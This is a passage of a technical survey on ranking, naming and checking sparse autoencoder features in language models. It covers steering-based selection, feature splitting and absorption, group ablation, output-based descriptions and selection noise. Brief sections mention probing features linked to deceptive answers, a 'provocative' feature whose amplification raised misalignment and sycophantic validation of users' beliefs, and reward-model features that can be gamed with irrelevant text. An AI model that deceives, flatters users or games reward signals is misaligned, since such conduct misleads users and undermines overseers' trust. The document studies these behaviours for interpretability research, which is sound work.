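Wang and colleagues propose another way to choose features, which doesn't use logit lens tokens. They amplify a feature on the prompt "From my experience," and measure how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changes. For a next-token distribution p, they define token confidence as the average negative log-probability of the k most likely tokens:

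C_k(p) = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

The score for a feature is the difference between the amplified and the original run:

ΔC_k = C_k(p_amplified) − C_k(p_original)

Despite the name, a lower C_k means that the model is more confident. Setting k = 1, which uses only the most likely token, gave the best results. If amplifying a feature raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.8, C₁ falls from 1.61 to 0.22 and the score is −1.39.

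The top token can differ between runs, and the score doesn't depend on which token it is, so the method can find features whose logit lens tokens are uninformative. But a feature could also score highly by making the model repeat a meaningless fragment or by making the prediction much less certain. Wang and colleagues therefore use the score to find candidates. They take small sets of features from both extremes of the score, steer with each set, and keep the set that works best for each SAE.

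They describe the amplification as multiplying the feature's activation by 10. Taken literally, this would do nothing to a feature that is inactive on the prompt, so the method would miss such features, as ablation does. Arad and colleagues avoid this by adding a fixed amount instead.

| Average steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
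| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but that number seems to be a difference in percentage points. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, the improvement over no selection is 146% with their method and 75% with the output score, a gap of 71 points. The gaps for the other two models are 62 and 24 points, and the three gaps average 52.52 points. Relative to the output score's results, their method's improvements are 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average.

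Even the 30% advantage may be an overestimate, because keeping the best of several small sets favours sets that scored well by chance, although both methods used sets of the same size. The advantage also varied between SAE designs. The output score did better in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and design, in one case by 0.389 to 0.143. All of the averages are low on a scale that goes up to 2.

### The correlation after selection

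Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison of rankings using each SAE's steering score after feature selection. Tau fell from 0.298 to 0.082 (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.22), so there was no longer clear evidence of a relationship between interpretability and usefulness for steering. They conclude that the two diverge most among the features that steer best.

The result is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. The interpretability score is still the average over 100 random features, but the steering score now comes from a few selected ones. The test therefore measures whether the interpretability of an SAE's typical feature predicts how well its best features steer, not whether the selected features are themselves easy to describe. Averages over a few features are also noisier, which would push tau towards zero even if the underlying relationship hadn't changed.

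The evidence is thin for Wang and colleagues' further claim that the correlation can become negative. The negative values within particular designs and models are all compatible with zero. The clearest result in any group is positive, a tau of 0.47 for TopK SAEs.

In the preprint of the same study, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had instead compared interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, and found a tau of −0.069. Using percentage gain biases tau towards negative values, because the same improvement is a smaller percentage gain for an SAE that already steers well.

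### A strong result and a fragile one

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how well SAE steering works. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can outperform simple baselines and that AxBench's results understate their performance. Ronge and colleagues stress-tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it was fragile and depended on the layer and steering strength.

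Jørgensen and Hansen start by replacing the labels. They take posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, and use the tags that people gave their posts as candidate labels. For each feature and tag, they predict that a post has the tag if the feature fires on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They try thresholds from 5% to 95% and keep the one with the best score:

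F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts correctly predicted to have the tag, FP the number wrongly predicted to have it, and FN the number of tagged posts the feature missed. The weight w adjusts for how common the tag is. With their settings, a false positive counts about ten times as much as a miss for a tag on 1% of posts, so the best matches are features that rarely fire outside their topic.

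They drop tags with too few posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then keep the 50 best matches per forum. They steer the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B at two layers by fixing a feature's activation at one of 20 values between 100 and 575. They choose the value for each feature using some instructions and measure the result on others.

On several forums, the selected features scored about the same as AxBench's published figure for LoRA. They still did worse than prompting, the simplest baseline, so the claim in the title doesn't hold for it. Some of the improvement probably comes from the tags being easier concepts than typical automatic labels, since prompting also improved with the tags. But the choice of features mattered too, because the selected features steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels.

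Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference. This is surprising because, in the previous section, rankings based on activations often failed to find features with large effects. One possible reason is that matching features to tags already removes many of the features that the output score would reject. A feature has to fire on at least 5% of a post's tokens to match a tag, which favours features for a whole topic over detectors of a single word like "primary". The threshold of 0.001 was also lenient. In Arad and colleagues' test, the same threshold raised the AxBench score only from 0.293 to 0.373 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.415 at layer 31.

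The Stack Exchange experiment and the stress test used different models and SAEs, but they differed mainly in what they measured. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for the features that best matched any of many tags, tuned each one and averaged the results. Ronge and colleagues examined how steering changed with the layer and the strength, and reported individual cases rather than a benchmark average. A method that works well at its best settings can still fail at many others.

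The need to tune each feature separately is a sign of the sensitivity that Ronge and colleagues describe. But the strengths that Jørgensen and Hansen chose on one set of instructions also gave good average results on others. So well-matched features don't need a new strength for every prompt, at least when the prompts are of a similar kind.

Tuning the steering strength for each feature may not explain why Jørgensen and Hansen's scores are higher than AxBench's. They write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wang and colleagues say it tuned the strength for each one. If Wang and colleagues are right, the better choice of features and the simpler concepts probably explain more of the gain.

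The Stack Exchange result also depends on being free to choose the concept. Only the 50 best matches were kept, so the result shows that some features steer well towards some topics. Someone who needs a particular behaviour may find that no feature matches it closely. They should expect to try several features, layers and strengths, and to compare the result with prompting the model for that behaviour.

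## When an effect is spread over several features

Ablation and attribution usually rank features one at a time. This can miss a large effect when several features share it.

Suppose later layers can get the same information from either of two features, with activations a and b, and the metric is

m = 2 · min(1, a + b)

With a = b = 1, the metric is 2. Setting either feature to zero leaves a + b = 1, so the metric is still 2. Both gradients are zero because the metric stops rising once a + b reaches 1. But setting both features to zero lowers the metric by 2. Exact ablation and attribution would both rank these features at the bottom, although together they account for the whole metric. Exact ablation solves saturation in a single feature, but not saturation across two features.

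Integrated gradients works here if all features move towards zero together. Each feature's slope is 0 over the first half of the path and 2 over the second half. The average is 1, so each feature gets an estimate of −1, and the two estimates add up to the true effect. If each feature moved on its own path, both estimates would be zero.

An effect can also spread over features that aren't redundant. If 50 features each add 0.05 to the metric, their joint effect is 2.5, but a single feature with an effect of 0.3 ranks above each of them. The individual estimates can be exactly right, but it is still hard to know which 50 to add up.

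Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A token with 100 active features has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five.

### Splitting

Feature splitting divides one concept among several features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a simple case in an SAE for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, where one feature fires on tokens that start with lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with uppercase "L". Both would be easy to label and find.

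Splitting a concept over several features lowers each feature's average effect, because each one represents the concept on only some of the prompts. Suppose a concept changes the metric by 2 on every prompt, but ten features each represent it on a different tenth of the prompts. Each feature then has an average effect of 0.2, so a feature that changes the metric by 0.5 on every prompt would rank above all ten.

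To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier for the concept on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03, they count that feature as part of a split. The method requires labelled examples of the concept, so it works only when the investigator already suspects what the features represent.

Other splits are much harder to interpret. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) studied GPT-2 Small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The correct name comes first in half of the sentence patterns and second in the other half. Although the order of the names has only two possible values, SAEs trained on such sentences divided it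 among ten or more features. Each feature had no clear meaning and fired on a small group of sentences, with little overlap between the groups. A labelling model would probably describe whatever the sentences in one group happened to have in common and not mention the order of the names.

### Absorption

In feature absorption, a more specific feature can fire in place of a general one because the specific feature's decoder direction also includes the general concept.

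Chanin and colleagues showed this with a spelling task. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few worked examples followed by a prompt like "dog has the first letter:", and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. They also trained a linear probe to read the first letter from the state at the word's token.

In an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead. Ablating feature 1085 had a far larger effect on this word than ablating any other feature.

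The decoder direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the state. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 and repeated the ablation, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. Its effect on spelling therefore came from the "starts with S" component it had absorbed.

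The sparsity penalty explains why SAEs learn this. Suppose the state for "short" contains the "starts with S" direction with strength 3 and a perpendicular direction for the word itself with strength 4. Two separate features need activations of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. One feature that points along the combined direction gives the same reconstruction with an activation of only √(3² + 4²) = 5. The single feature therefore gets a lower penalty whether training penalises the sum of the activations or the number of active features. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that both kinds of sparsity constraint favour splitting and absorption when the reconstruction is equally good.

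Chanin and colleagues also reproduced absorption in a toy model with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only with a more common one, the feature for the common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present.

Averaged over many words, the effect of "starts with S" is split between feature 6510 and every feature that has absorbed part of it. Ablating feature 6510 alone makes the first letter seem less important than it is, while feature 1085 matters only on prompts that contain "short". Their labels don't help much, because the label for feature 6510 would leave out the exceptions, and the label for feature 1085 would probably describe the word but not its spelling.

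Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. It also doesn't work after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to the final token, and ablating features at the word itself changes little.

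A feature can also include part of another concept that tends to occur with its own. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a toy model with five concepts, of which two were active on average. One concept was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of 2 active features recovered all five concepts, but at 1.8, the features for the other four each included part of that concept. In a larger toy model, an SAE with too few active features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct features and the same sparsity, so training favours the mixed features.

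Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active features. If they are right, parts of one concept's effect may appear in many features whose labels describe something else. Their evidence from language models is less direct than their evidence from toy models, because nobody knows the correct features of a language model. In Gemma-2-2B, the sparsity their method recommends also gave the best results when they used features to classify text.

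### Occlusion

An SAE may also fail to learn a concept that the model uses because the same activations contain a stronger concept. Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion and found it in one attention head's query, the vector that determines which tokens the head attends to. In the example sentence, the query contains information about both the correct name, "Mary", and the repeated name, "John".

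Removing information about either the correct name or the repeated name changed the difference between their log-probabilities by about 0.5, so the model uses both. But at the best settings Makelov and colleagues tried, the SAE had a reasonably accurate feature for 85% of the correct names and only 10% of the repeated ones.

The likely reason is that the vectors for the correct names are slightly longer, so omitting them adds more to the reconstruction error. When Makelov and colleagues shrank those vectors, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated names.

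In a ranking, the repeated name's effect would probably appear as small contributions from several other features, with the rest in the error term. None of those features' labels would mention the repeated name. A search for "John" might return only a feature for sentences where John is the correct answer.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can sometimes replace what an ablation removes. In the sentences about Mary and John, three attention heads in GPT-2 Small do most of the copying of the correct name to the output. Eight backup heads do more of it when researchers disable those three. A feature that the main heads depend on could therefore have a small ablation effect even though the model normally uses it.

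A backup may do very little until the ablation, unlike the two redundant features in the opening example, so an investigator who looks only at features active on the original prompt may overlook it. Repeating the ablation while holding the suspected backups at their original outputs can reveal whether they were compensating. If they were, the effect will be larger the second time.

Compensation doesn't affect when a feature fires, so a label based on activating text may be just as accurate. But it can make the label harder to check, because a faithfulness test may give a correct label a low score if ablating the feature hardly changes the output.

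### Effects in the error term

Part of an effect can also lie in the error term rather than in any feature. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the error into a part that a linear function of the model's state can predict and a remainder. Both parts raise the model's next-token loss roughly in proportion to their size.

A common way to measure how much the SAE misses overall is to replace the state with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. For an SAE with 16 million features, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the performance lost when the state was set to zero. Setting the state to zero does so much damage that even a modest reconstruction can score well, so a high score doesn't show that the missing part is small. The paper describes the compute needed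 to train a model with the same loss as a more natural measure. An average over ordinary text may also hide a large drop in performance on one behaviour.

Makelov and colleagues test a specific behaviour more directly. They replace the state with its average over the task's prompts plus the error term for the current prompt:

x → x̄ + (x − x̂)

This removes everything prompt-specific that the SAE reconstructs. If the model still does better than with x̄ alone, the error term contains information the model needs for the task. In this test on the sentences with two names, SAEs trained on those sentences did well, but SAEs trained on general web text did not.

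The error term has no label or logit lens tokens, so this test can't identify the missing concept. An investigator who finds a large error effect can try a larger dictionary or another layer, but neither is certain to help.

### How thinly an effect can spread

The small experiment on Gemma-2-2B that compared zero and mean ablation also measured how many features contribute to copying. The model was given a random sequence in which token A was followed by token B, and when A appeared again, it had to predict B. With the SAE in place, it predicted B correctly about 58% of the time. The experimenter ranked 16,384 features by how much more active they were on these sequences than on control sequences, then ablated the top features together.

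| Features ablated | Drop in accuracy, percentage points | Average drop per added feature |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| Top 10 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| Top 25 | 8.9 | 0.28 |
| Top 50 | 10.1 | 0.05 |

Random sets of 50 features lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, so the ranking found features that matter. But the top five caused only about a quarter of the drop that the top 50 did, so an investigator who stopped at five would have missed most of the measured effect.

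The figures come from one person's informal study of one layer of one model. The experimenter ranked features by activation difference, so some of the apparent spread could be due to features in the wrong order. With a ranking by ablation effect, the first five might have accounted for more of the effect. The model kept most of its accuracy even without the top 50 features, so other features, the error term or later layers may also support the copying.

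### Different features from different random seeds

When the experimenter retrained the SAE from two other random seeds, ablating the top 50 features lowered accuracy by 18.8 and 12.2 points. Each SAE's top five included a feature with roughly the same label about the second occurrence of a recent token, but the specific features in the ranking varied.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this variation across whole dictionaries. They paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

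Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the same part of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Overlap was higher for smaller SAEs and for those that penalise the sum of activations. Shared features tended to have better label scores, but many unshared features also had good labels, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

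The same effect might belong to one feature in one SAE and be spread over several in another, so a feature's rank depends partly on how the SAE's training run happened to divide the model's state into features.

Features with similar directions can have different effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in models that process images. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match in an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. The second ablation counted as reproducing the first if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

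That happened for 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs in three settings, and for no pairs when Li shuffled the matches. The settings differed in model, layer and dictionary size, so it isn't clear why the rates varied. In the setting with the lowest rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 still failed.

Simple splitting explains few of the failures. If one SAE had merely split a feature from the other into several, a group of those features should have reproduced the ablation. Li tried groups of up to eight features and a weighted combination of the whole dictionary. The weighted combination raised successes only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560 in the worst setting, and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best.

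Li also found that comparing what the two features add to the state at the SAE's own layer can predict whether an ablation will carry over. This check is quick because it doesn't require running the later layers, and it was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first test images. An investigator with two SAEs for the same layer could use it, but it may be less accurate in language models.

### Ablating groups of features

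The most direct way to measure a joint effect is to ablate the features together. An investigator can start with the top 10, 25 and 50 features by attribution and plot the effect against the number of features ablated. Ablating random groups with the same number of features provides a baseline. Preferably, these ablations should change the model's activations by a similar amount, since large edits can disrupt the model for unrelated reasons.

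The whole curve is more informative than the effect of one group. The experimenter in the copying study warned that even a sharp drop from a few features doesn't prove that the model concentrates the behaviour in those features, because the SAE could have absorbed a widely spread signal into them.

Finding the best group is harder than testing one. Makelov and colleagues take a prompt with state x and a second prompt with state x*, which differs in only one property, such as the correct name. They look for at most k features to remove from x or add from x* so that the edited state is as close as possible to x*:

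minimise ‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ + Σ fⱼ*dⱼ − x*‖

The first sum covers the removed features and the second covers the added ones. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case efficiently. The paper instead uses a greedy search, which builds the edit one feature at a time.

When SAEs were trained on the task's own sentences, removing one feature and adding another was often enough, and changing more features helped only slightly. Edits using the best SAEs came close to edits using vectors computed from labelled examples. But in another task, where the SAEs were trained on a small story model's general training text, changing up to eight features was less effective than using vectors from labelled examples.

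A search that compares states can find the two redundant features from the opening example. A greedy search that removes features according to their effect on the metric would have no basis for selecting either one, because removing one alone doesn't change the metric. However, a small remaining distance between states doesn't guarantee a small difference in behaviour, and Makelov and colleagues describe their objective as a heuristic.

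Another option is to ablate all the candidates, then restore them one at a time. In the opening example, restoring either feature raises the metric from 0 to 2. This shows that either feature is enough by itself, but not that both must be ablated to stop the behaviour.

### Learning a sparse mask

A sparse mask chooses a group by giving every feature a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusting all the weights together. The mask that Tiwari and colleagues used on deceptive answers approximates the probe's output m with

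m̂ = Σ aᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the feature's weight in the mask and w is the probe's direction. Training minimises

mean squared error between m̂/s and m/s + λ Σ aᵢ

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's output and λ is 0.01. All the weights start at 0.5. Features that help reproduce the probe's output keep high weights, while the penalty pushes the others towards zero.

This can find redundant features. If the probe reads a + b in the opening example, the mask needs both features to reproduce the probe's output, even though one could be enough for later layers. But the group may have no effect if the model doesn't use the probe's direction.

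An investigator could instead fit the mask to the model's output, but each training step would then require a backward pass through the later layers. The penalty could also make the mask drop redundant features. In the opening example, keeping either a or b is enough to hold the metric at 2, so the mask could reduce the penalty by dropping the other. The resulting group would be sufficient for the behaviour, but ablating it would not change the metric.

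### Grouping features by direction

Features with similar decoder directions have similar immediate effects on the state, so an investigator can cluster them without labels, then add up the attributions within each cluster or ablate each cluster. Jin and colleagues use the same idea during training, treating a high cosine similarity between decoder directions as a sign that two features may be redundant.

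Clustering should work best for splits whose parts point in nearly the same direction. It would probably miss feature 1085, whose direction is mostly about "short" and has a similarity of only 0.12 with the first-letter probe. Lowering the threshold enough to include it would bring in many unrelated features. Grouping features that fire together doesn't solve this either, because split features often fire on different texts, and absorption keeps the general feature inactive where the specific one fires.

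### Training dictionaries differently

SAEs could also be trained to give more weight to directions that affect the output. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found in *Features that Make a Difference* that the size of a random change to a model's activations only weakly predicted its effect on the loss. Changes of the same size could differ in effect by up to a factor of 1,000, depending on their direction.

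Their gradient-aware SAE keeps the k features with the highest values of

zᵢ + β zᵢ |g · dᵢ|

where zᵢ is the activation before selection, g is the gradient of the model's loss and β is a constant. The second part is proportional to the size of the feature's attribution. Training still minimises reconstruction error, but features with a large estimated effect are more likely to be selected and therefore to learn.

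At layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, steering with these features raised the probability of their logit lens tokens more than five times as much, on average, as steering with ordinary TopK features. This was mostly because fewer of them had no effect, rather than because a few were unusually strong. The evidence comes only from a small model. The selection also uses the gradient of the general next-token loss, which may not reflect the behaviour under investigation. It gives no extra weight to redundant features whose gradients are zero.

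End-to-end SAEs are trained to make the model's predictions from the reconstructed state match its original predictions. Olmo and colleagues report that their features nevertheless seem to have less influence than those of ordinary SAEs. One proposed explanation is that training finds states that produce the right output but that the model wouldn't normally reach.

Other methods are designed to reduce splitting and absorption. Jin and colleagues add a penalty that compares activations across a batch of texts. Suppose a concept has an activation of 1 on each of two tokens. If one feature represents both, its activation vector has length √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. If two features represent one token each, each vector has length 1, for a total of 2. Penalising the total length therefore favours the single feature. The penalty applies to each feature and its nearest neighbour, and is stronger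 when their decoder directions are more similar, so that unrelated features don't merge.

On Gemma-2-2B, the penalty reduced splitting and absorption compared with the same SAE design without it, and reconstruction was about as good. Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one, had even less splitting and absorption but worse reconstruction. The worse reconstruction could move some of the effect from hard-to-find features into the error term.

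Allowing more active features per token should also reduce absorption, but Paulo and Belrose found that it lowers the overlap between dictionaries trained with different seeds. Most investigators have to use the dictionaries already available for their model, because training a new one takes far more compute than testing groups of features.

Jin and colleagues warn that their penalty may suppress distinct concepts whose directions are moderately similar. Its mathematical guarantee also depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked. A feature that merged two concepts might rank higher, but its label would have to cover both meanings.

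## Naming and checking the features that a ranking returns

A ranking by effect returns index numbers. The investigator still has to work out what feature 11612 represents, and its label may be as vague as it was before the search. But the investigator now has a short list of features to explain instead of a whole dictionary, and knows some prompts on which each one matters.

Describing features by their effects often works better than relying on activating texts alone. The results still need checking, because every ranking has a top feature, even when none of its features has a real effect.

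### Describing a feature from its effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) proposes two ways to label a feature without using activating texts. VocabProj uses the logit lens to find the 50 tokens that the feature promotes most and the 50 that it suppresses most, then asks a language model to summarise them. TokenChange runs the model on 32 random passages, once normally and once with the feature fixed at a high activation. It then averages the change in each token's logit and asks a language model to describe the tokens that changed most. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes the effect of later layers.

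Gur-Arieh and colleagues test each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, the researchers steer the studied model with the feature while it continues openings such as "I think", then repeat this with two random features. A judge model reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

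The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, for SAEs on the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B and on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small.

| Description written from | Llama, input | Llama, output | GPT-2, input | GPT-2, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| All three kinds of data together | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
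| The three descriptions joined | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

Descriptions from activating texts are much better than output-based descriptions at predicting when a feature fires. Output-based descriptions have a smaller and less consistent advantage on the output test. VocabProj beat activating texts by about 7 points on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, but it did not beat them in either model in the table. Combining the sources gave the best or nearly the best result on both tests.

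The best output score in the table is only 55.5%. A judge would get the same score by recognising the right texts a third of the time and guessing the rest of the time. Some of the failures may be due to the test, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call fairly noisy.

They also compared the descriptions from activating texts and from VocabProj for 100 features, counting only descriptions that passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the tokens expressed a more general concept than the texts, and for another 23%, the descriptions covered different but compatible aspects of the feature. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. One feature activates on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", so a label based on only one of the two descriptions would be inadequate.

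*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports that combining sources also helps in models that process images. The researchers add a feature to the image encoder's state while it processes an empty image, then ask the model what it sees. The descriptions improved on four measures when the researchers also gave the model the images that activate the feature most.

Output-based descriptions are especially useful for features with no known activating texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and wrote prompts based on each feature's output-based description and tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. In most of these cases, a single word after the beginning-of-text token activated the feature, which is weak evidence that it would activate in ordinary writing.

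Both methods can only describe effects that tokens in the vocabulary can express. A feature that tracks a token's position in a sentence, for example, may have no meaningful list of tokens.

### One feature with three descriptions

The feature that ranked first in both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's case studies has logit lens tokens such as "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "revolt" and "evil". GPT-5 summarised the web texts that activate it most as "long-form political argumentation" about topics such as governance and ideological conflict, and described completions steered with it as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". The researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

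Amplifying this feature increased misalignment by 53% in one study and undesirable validation of users' beliefs by 40% in the other. The 53% is presumably in percentage points, because the model had shown no misaligned behaviour before steering.

Someone investigating why a model gives harmful health advice or agrees with users too readily would have little reason to search for "political argumentation". The promoted tokens are a better clue to the misalignment, but they suggest anger more than agreement. Only the steering experiment connects the feature to undesirable validation.

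All three descriptions can be correct because they describe different things. The web texts show where the feature fires, the tokens show what its direction would promote if no later layer changed it, and the completions show what happens when someone amplifies it. None of them shows what the feature contributes at its normal activation on the prompts that produced the bad answers. The feature might make those answers only slightly more extreme. To find out, an investigator could ablate it on those prompts and compare the new answers with the old ones.

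### Ranking first and naming afterwards

A reward model scores how good an answer is, and developers use the score to train chatbots. Its output is a single number, which an investigator can use as the metric. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Logan Riggs ranked the features of a 7-billion-parameter reward model before trying to name any of them.

He used SAEs at six layers, each with about 32,000 features. At each layer, he estimated every feature's effect on the reward with integrated gradients, kept the top 300, and measured their exact effects by ablation. Ablating every feature would have taken about 100 times as much compute. To interpret a feature, he read the answers whose reward changed most when he removed it. These may not be the answers on which the feature was most active.

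Feature 11612 fires when the assistant says "I don't know". Removing it raised the reward of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the reward for URLs and repeated text, or raised it when the assistant admitted to being wrong.

Riggs then treated each name as a prediction and wrote new prompts to test it. One feature seemed to respond to "No problem!" after "Thank you". Adding the irrelevant text "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the answer's reward.

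The features usually explained only part of the difference in reward. Ablating the five most important URL features together still left a reward gap between answers with and without a URL. Ablating four features for the "thank you" exchange removed the whole advantage on only some prompts. For repeated text, Riggs found a second feature that fires on punctuation after the repetition, and ablating both features brought the rewards closer together but didn't equalise them.

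Some names failed the test altogether. Features for film titles and famous people affected the reward in the original data, but Riggs couldn't write new prompts in which they did. He suspects they belong to a group of features for items in a list. The study also covered only the 2,000 pairs of answers with the largest reward differences, out of about 155,000, so it would miss features that matter only in less extreme cases.

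One reader asked whether the SAEs had done better than reading answers with high and low scores. Another counted strings in the training data and found "https://" only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199. That count explains, without an SAE, why the model gives answers with URLs lower scores, but it doesn't identify the features responsible or show how the model handles the 199 exceptions. Riggs's study shows that ranking features before naming them can lead to names that make correct predictions. It doesn't show that an SAE was needed to find those names, because he had left a baseline for future work.

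### Effects that change with the context

A name like "provocative" is most useful if the feature has roughly the same effect wherever it fires. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduce a way to check this, called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. For every prompt c on which a feature is active, they run the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature, and take the difference:

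Δ(c) = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

Each difference is a vector with one entry per vocabulary item. Comparing the vectors from all the prompts shows how consistent the feature's effect is. If the feature always has the same effect, the vectors point in nearly the same direction and the average cosine similarity between them is close to 1.

Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. On four prompts, the words to copy are "apple", "car", "stone" and "ring", and removing the feature lowers only the logit of the correct word. The four vectors of logit changes are perpendicular, so their average similarity is 0. The feature does the same job on every prompt, but no single list of promoted tokens would describe it.

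Hoang and colleagues call a feature like this pointer-like, because it supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. A value-like feature represents fixed information, such as a fact about Paris. Hoang and colleagues looked for both kinds in three SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They took the value-like features from a task about which country a city is in. They took the pointer-like features from four tasks that involve copying, following rules stated in the prompt, or translating from examples, and required these features to be active on at least 90% of each task's examples.

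Of the 239 selections of pointer-like features across the tasks and SAEs, only three had a single consistent direction, and another three had effects confined to a few directions. The effects were diffuse in 74 cases, and the other 159 fit none of these categories.

Of the 10,632 value-like features with at least eight usable prompts, only 25 pushed the output in a single consistent direction. Value-like features still had more structured effects, since between 14% and 36% of them, depending on the SAE, had some simpler structure, usually a few directions.

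The exact counts depend on cut-offs chosen by Hoang and colleagues, who describe them as reporting thresholds, not universal constants. The results also come from a middle layer, where a change still has to pass through half the model. Features near the output may be more consistent.

A feature without a consistent direction can still matter a great deal. In one task, the prompt assigns a label to each set of trigger words. For example, "produce" and "smell" might mean that the answer is "find". Hoang and colleagues kept only the examples the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. When they removed all nine pointer-like features they had found for this task in a TopK SAE, accuracy fell to 18.4%.

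For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of nine features that fired about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. Accuracy stayed at 93.6% on average. In the other 11 combinations of task and SAE, removing the selected features also lowered accuracy more than removing matched controls, although in one case the gap was small (95.7% against 98.3%).

None of the nine features had a single consistent direction. A useful label for such a feature would describe an operation and when it happens, such as "raises the logit of whichever answer the prompt has assigned to these trigger words". An investigator could test that label by changing the assigned answer in the prompt and checking whether the feature's effect moves to the new answer.

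A value-like feature with several output directions can keep the name of its concept, but the label should also include which outputs change in which kinds of prompt. If no pattern is visible, the label can still record a measured effect without going beyond what the experiment showed. For example, the label for the nine features above could note that removing all of them lowers accuracy on the trigger-word task by about 82 points.

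### Why the top effect may be noise

Suppose an investigator tests 2,000 features that have no real effect on average. On individual prompts, their measured effects vary with a standard deviation of 1.4, so with 50 prompts the standard error of each average is 1.4/√50, or about 0.2. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of the 2,000 estimates will be about 3.4 standard errors above zero:

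3.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.7

This looks like a substantial effect, and a language model will probably give the feature a plausible label. A feature with a real effect of 0.5 has about a 16% chance of getting an estimate above 0.7, so it will probably rank lower.

The solution is to choose features on one set of prompts and measure their effects again on another. On new prompts, the feature with no effect averages 0 and the real one still averages 0.5. Even for real features, effect sizes from the first set shouldn't be reported as final, because picking the largest estimates favours ones that are too high. If the true effects of the 2,000 features were also normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2, about half of the top estimate would be noise on average.

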